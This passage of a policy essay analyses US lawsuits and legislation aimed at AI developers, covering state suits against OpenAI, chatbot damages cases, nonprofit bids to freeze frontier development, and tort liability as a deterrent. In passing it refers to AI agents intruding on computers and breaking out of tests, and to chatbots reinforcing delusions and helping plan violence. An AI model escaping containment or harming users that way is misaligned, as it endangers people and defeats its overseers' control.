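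Rivalry with China can also help a bill. When her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". The chip restrictions may pass this year because members of Congress fear China.

Ordinary legislative division, largely unrelated to an AI race, best explains Congress's delay so far. The two parties' negotiators disagreed about whether federal law should replace state law and who should test the models. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. Since the election, some incoming committee heads have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

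California and New York passed AI regulation where the federal government failed, even though many of the same companies lobbied there. This suggests that neither competition between companies nor fear of China is enough to block regulation. Both states had governors who wanted a deal and one party in control of the whole state government. The comparison is rough, because governors aren't responsible for national defence and may take the China argument less seriously than a president does.

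That difference could matter more in 2027. Congress has not yet sent Trump a frontier AI bill, but if the new majorities agree on one, his views on China could decide whether it becomes law. Matching commitments from Beijing would remove one of his reasons for a veto, but they would not settle whether states may set stricter rules than the federal law.

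## Lawsuits against AI developers and the speed of capability growth

Courts can act without waiting for Congress because state laws on negligence, deceptive business practices and public nuisance already apply to AI developers. By late October 2026, ten states were suing OpenAI under these laws. In November, four nonprofit groups asked a California judge to stop five developers from building anything more capable than their existing models.

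Most lawsuits, however, follow harm, so their value for safety depends on how they change what companies do next.

### Social media as a clock

The lawsuits over social media and children are almost over, so they give some idea of how long such litigation takes. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research in which Facebook, now called Meta, had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Families and school districts began to sue, and in October 2022 a federal panel assigned their cases to a single judge in California. Dozens of states sued Meta a year later.

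The first jury verdicts came in March 2026. New Mexico won $375 million in penalties from Meta, and a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and YouTube. In August Meta agreed to settle with other states, but Florida and New Mexico rejected the settlement. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts its value at $16.7 billion, while Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* puts it at $18 billion.

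A girl who was 13 when the research became public was 18 by the time of the settlement. Even $18 billion is about a month of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate, so the threat of paying it might not have changed Meta's decisions in 2021.

Lawsuits against AI developers may move faster than those against social media companies. Social media companies argued that a 1996 federal law protected them from liability for what their users post, and judges spent years deciding how far that protection went. An AI developer will find this defence harder to use because its own product generates the text.

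### Damages suits over chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The case moved quickly, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, less than 15 months after Garcia sued. Because they settled, no jury decided whether they were liable.

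The second well-known case bears directly on premise 1, that rivalry lowers safety effort. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that Sam Altman moved the release of GPT-4o, the model their son used, up to 13 May 2024 to release it a day before Google announced a new Gemini model. They say this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If the Raines' lawyers can prove the allegation from OpenAI's own records, those records would be better evidence for premise 1 than anything the company has published about the Hugging Face attack.

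The third group of cases concerns a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which two people died. Victims' families and survivors say ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot's developer isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect the company from her suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs then amended their claims, and in late November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). More than 19 months after the shooting, the two sides were still arguing about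 whether the law allows such a claim.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in mid-October, besides 29 about copyright.

### Suits that ask a court to stop development

Some of the plaintiffs of 2026 want more than money.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Main claims | Order sought | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June; motion on 28 September | Deceptive practices, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards; no minors on ChatGPT | Motion pending in mid-November; no known ruling since |
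| Eight other states | October | Deceptive practices, public nuisance | No self-improving OpenAI models unless the company can show they are aligned with human values | No known ruling |
| Texas | October | Deceptive practices | Changes to OpenAI's conduct, and penalties | No known ruling |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | Five developers to build and release nothing more capable than their best existing models | No known ruling |

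Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), James Uthmeier accuses the company and Sam Altman of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. He blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". The suit has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Uthmeier says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such users, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

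The parties spent the case's first summer disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI wanted a federal court. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claims, and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

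Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Besides the limits on new models and on minors, it would require OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's accuracy, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites the summer's agent intrusions and Altman's own support for slowing down. Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

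OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models. It had begun that pause eight days before Florida's motion, but it resumed training three days after the motion, without waiting for the judge to rule.

The eight states that sued in October are Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Their attorneys general come from both parties, and each sued in their own state's courts, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable, and that as a result it reinforces users' delusions and has helped people plan violence. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, gave the slowness of lawmaking (premise 3) as a reason to go to court, saying of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath".

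Texas sued OpenAI separately. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports an accusation much like Florida's, that OpenAI put market dominance ahead of users' safety, but mentions no request to stop the development of new models.

In the broadest suit, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit under California's Unfair Competition Law. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two court orders they want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day the nonprofits sued. The other would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research on more capable systems.

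### What a plaintiff must show

An ordinary injunction comes at the end of a case. To get one earlier, a plaintiff has to ask for a preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary one. In a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court said that a plaintiff in federal court must show four things:

- it will probably win the case;
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money can't put right later;
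- the harm to the plaintiff without the order outweighs the harm to the defendant with it;
- the order is in the public interest.

State courts have their own versions of this test. California judges mostly weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Florida judges have often presumed irreparable harm when the state is enforcing a law, which makes Uthmeier's task easier than a private plaintiff's.

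A California court that granted the nonprofits a preliminary injunction would normally also require them to post security, so that the defendants could recover their losses if they later won. A freeze could cost five of the world's most valuable AI businesses billions of dollars a month. The four nonprofits couldn't guarantee that much, so they would need a judge willing to set a much lower amount.

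### Why a freeze would be hard to win

The nonprofits must first show that they have standing, meaning the right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff and money to counter the practice, which is probably why the nonprofits say Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to AI risks. Federal courts apply a stricter rule, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain standing through its own spending. State attorneys general avoid this problem because consumer protection laws authorise them to sue.

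Speculative harm is a bigger obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs rely on executives' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about 25% that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". These warnings make it harder for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei did not say when things would go badly or whose model would be responsible, and the nonprofits have to connect the danger to what these defendants are doing now. A 25% chance of disaster is ample reason for a legislature to act, but it may not meet a legal test that requires harm to be likely.

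The agent intrusions are better evidence because they have already happened, but they support a narrower order than the one the nonprofits want. A judge worried about agents breaking out of tests could require better containment without stopping all development.

Florida's case has a similar mismatch between claims and remedy. Its claims mostly concern how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT and how the chatbot treats children. A ban on misleading advertisements or limits on minors' use would fit those claims well. Stopping OpenAI from developing new models is a far larger remedy, and much of that work takes place in California. In its original complaint, Florida asked the court to stop the company's practices "in the State of Florida".

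The eight states' condition would be hard to apply. The states would let OpenAI develop self-improving models if it could show that the models were aligned with human values, but OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. An injunction has to be clear enough for a company to know whether it is obeying. Without an accepted test for alignment, this one would either work as a complete ban or lead to a long argument between experts.

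Whether software is a product matters mainly for the damages suits and for Florida's strict liability claim. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. The judge in the Garcia case accepted that an app's design can count as a product. OpenAI is still contesting this, and one federal judge's early ruling does not bind other judges.

Free speech law could protect some of what the companies do. It does not protect deceptive advertising, so a judge can stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe if that is untrue. But the companies could argue that software is expression and that a ban on developing it would restrict speech before anyone had used the result. That argument would be weaker against an order limited to containment, because containment concerns what a system does to other people's computers.

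Judges may also decide that the question belongs to Congress. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by young people who wanted the government to phase out fossil fuels. The court accepted much of their evidence about climate change but held that judges had no power to order, design and supervise such a plan. Freezing frontier AI would be simpler to order than phasing out fossil fuels, but a court would still have to keep deciding, for years, which models were more capable than others.

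One recent ruling suggests that courts may be less deferential than the companies hope. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines at its Mississippi data centre. The Justice Department joined in on xAI's side, arguing that the suit threatened national security because the military uses xAI's models. In October Judge Debra Brown found those concerns irrelevant to whether the case could proceed, and she later refused xAI's request to dismiss it (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). This is modest evidence against premise 4, that rivalry weakens the law. However, the NAACP had a detailed statute to rely on, and national security could still matter if the NAACP asks for an injunction, since it was largely why the Supreme Court sided with the Navy in the sonar case.

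### Suing one competitor or all of them

The ten states are suing only OpenAI. If Florida won its injunction, OpenAI would have to slow down while Anthropic, Google and xAI carried on. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to Florida that safety policies should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company" (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). This argument is self-interested but fair, because in Gan's model one company slowing down alone removed much less of the danger than a rule for every company.

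Competition can also encourage enforcement as well as obstruct it, since a company can benefit from a lawsuit against its rival. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was funding the Senate campaign of the Texas attorney general who sued OpenAI. Nothing shows that Musk influenced the suit, but he had a competitive reason to welcome it.

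The nonprofits, which accuse the main American developers of racing recklessly, avoid the problem by suing them together, although Chinese developers would be unaffected. Bot Mutiny also reports a suit that makes the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Amodei had warned that coordination might be legally difficult, and this case could discourage it even if the plaintiffs lose.

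### How far capability could grow during a lawsuit

A simple formula shows why people worry about the pace of courts. If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

growth = 2^(duration ÷ doubling time).

If task length doubles every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold over a three-year lawsuit, or about 5.1 doublings. If it doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold, or nine doublings.

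Estimates of the speed of capability growth vary widely. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models complete 50% of the time had doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected its method, which reduced the results for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, task length would grow about 380-fold in three years.

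| | Duration | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's motion, up to mid-November | 1.5 months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Florida's suit, until its return to state court | 3.5 months | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Garcia's suit, until settlement | 14.5 months | 4-fold | 12-fold | 31-fold |
| A three-year lawsuit | 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold | about 5,000-fold |
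| Social-media suits, from consolidation to Meta's settlement | 46.6 months | about 100-fold | about 3,200-fold | over 60,000-fold |

The largest numbers in the table are a reason to doubt it. METR thinks its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, 35-fold growth would give a task of 14 working weeks, and 512-fold growth would give one of about four working years. Growth of 60,000-fold would give a task of almost 500 working years, which nobody could test, and it isn't clear what a task that long would mean.

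There are other reasons to treat the formula as an illustration. The trend could slow if developers run short of computing power, money or useful training data, or it could speed up if AI accelerates its own development. Task length also doesn't measure harm. The chatbots in the Garcia and Raine cases were conversing with teenagers, which doesn't require the ability to work alone for hours. A model that can do a task 35 times as long is not 35 times as dangerous, and it could be safer than an earlier model if its developer has fixed that model's faults.

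A slow judgment can still be useful after the models have changed. If a court decides in 2028 that a chatbot is a product, the ruling will also apply to chatbots released that year. A principle about who is responsible stays useful much longer than an order about particular features, as the judges in the Microsoft case found when they had to choose a remedy for conduct that was six years old.

The order the nonprofits want is tied to what the companies had built by 12 November 2026, so it would become more disruptive the longer the case took. If a court granted it after three years, the companies would presumably have to withdraw every better model released in the meantime, including some that hospitals and businesses had come to depend on. Few judges would want to order that. This is the part of the Collingridge dilemma in which a technology is hard to control once it is widely used, and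 it means the nonprofits probably won't get a useful order unless they get it early.

### How courts can act sooner

Courts can issue orders before anyone has been hurt. In September 1983, the activist Jeremy Rifkin's foundation and other plaintiffs sued over an NIH-approved experiment in which University of California scientists planned to spray genetically altered bacteria on plants outdoors. A federal judge halted the experiment in May 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. An appeals court upheld that order in 1985 but threw out a wider ban on NIH approving similar experiments, and scientists carried out the first such field test in 1987.

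In that case, Rifkin didn't have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous, because a federal statute required an assessment that NIH hadn't done. The order could end once NIH completed the assessment. No comparable law requires AI developers to complete a safety assessment before training a model. If the FRONTIER Act or a state law required one, a court could stop a developer that skipped it and wouldn't have to decide whether AI might destroy the world. How quickly courts can act therefore depends partly on legislatures, which makes premise 3 relevant here too.

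Lawsuits can also change companies' behaviour before any judge has ruled. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. At a doubling time of four months, capability grows by only 19% in a month. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators, journalists and parents, but the lawsuits very likely contributed to these changes.

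Lawsuits also help by letting each side demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In Musk's own case against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the jury in May 2026. In one, he wrote that the founders "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". Florida quoted the diary in its complaint less than a month later, so a dispute between competitors produced evidence that a state could use against one of them.

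OpenAI's published reports on the Hugging Face attack leave open whether competition made anyone hurry. Lawyers in a damages suit could look for evidence of this by requesting the messages in which staff decided to restart the cyber evaluations on 7 July. But a settlement usually ends that search, and companies may be willing to pay a lot to keep such messages private.

Defendants can't always use appeals to delay a case before trial. In November a Florida appeals court refused to intervene in the state's child-safety case against Meta, because Meta had not shown that defending itself would cause irreparable harm (Bolado (2026), *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*).

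### Liability as a deterrent

Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to be careful from the start. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, develops this argument for AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On this view, even a late judgment can encourage caution, because a company that is sure it will have to pay in 2030 should take precautions in 2026.

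Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A company that would have to pay for the whole accident saves 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, on average, so it takes the precaution whether or not its rivals do.

If the company has only $4 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it just $40 million on average and is no longer worth buying. The victims would bear the remaining $6 billion of harm. This is the main weakness of using liability to prevent mass-casualty harm, and it gets worse as the possible harm grows.

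Weil proposes that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts also charge it for the risk of a disaster of the same kind whose damages it couldn't pay. Suppose the carelessness in the example also causes 100 minor break-ins for every disaster. A court could add $60 million in punitive damages for each break-in, which is the missing $6 billion divided by 100. Besides reducing the chance of disaster, the precaution would prevent one minor break-in on average, saving the company another $60 million. That would bring its total saving back to $100 million, so it would take the precaution.

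This is a clever solution, and the Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of accident it is meant for. But a jury would have to estimate how many such attacks occur for every disaster, which nobody knows. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a break-in cost its victim $1 million, that guideline would allow up to $9 million, far short of $60 million. Legislatures could probably change some of these rules, but that would take time as well.

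Weil also favours requiring AI developers to carry insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer beforehand, and it can charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't like what it finds. It could do this every year, while a trial takes much longer. However, insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has had few. They also can't pay for a catastrophe larger than their reserves, so insurance extends the range of harms that liability can deter but doesn't remove the limit.

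Anthropic set terms in November for a sale of shares worth up to $64.35 billion, according to EconoTimes. A company that can raise that much could pay compensation for a great many individual deaths and injuries, but the entire sale would not cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from misaligned agents.

A company might try to pay claimants less by filing for bankruptcy. Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggests that OpenAI's lawyers must be considering this, and points to Johnson & Johnson, which put a subsidiary into bankruptcy to deal with claims that its baby powder caused cancer. Courts rejected this three times, so a financially healthy company can't count on bankruptcy to escape its debts. A developer that had run out of money could use bankruptcy, and the people it had harmed would have to share what was left.

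Deterrence also depends on managers thinking an accident is likely enough to worry about, and Boeing's perhaps never did. OpenAI's leaders did not understand in early July what its agents were doing, so the prospect of paying damages could not have made them respond to the danger. Liability works best for harms that a company has been warned about and can afford to pay for. Since the lawsuits of 2024 and 2025, harm to teenagers who confide in chatbots has met both conditions.
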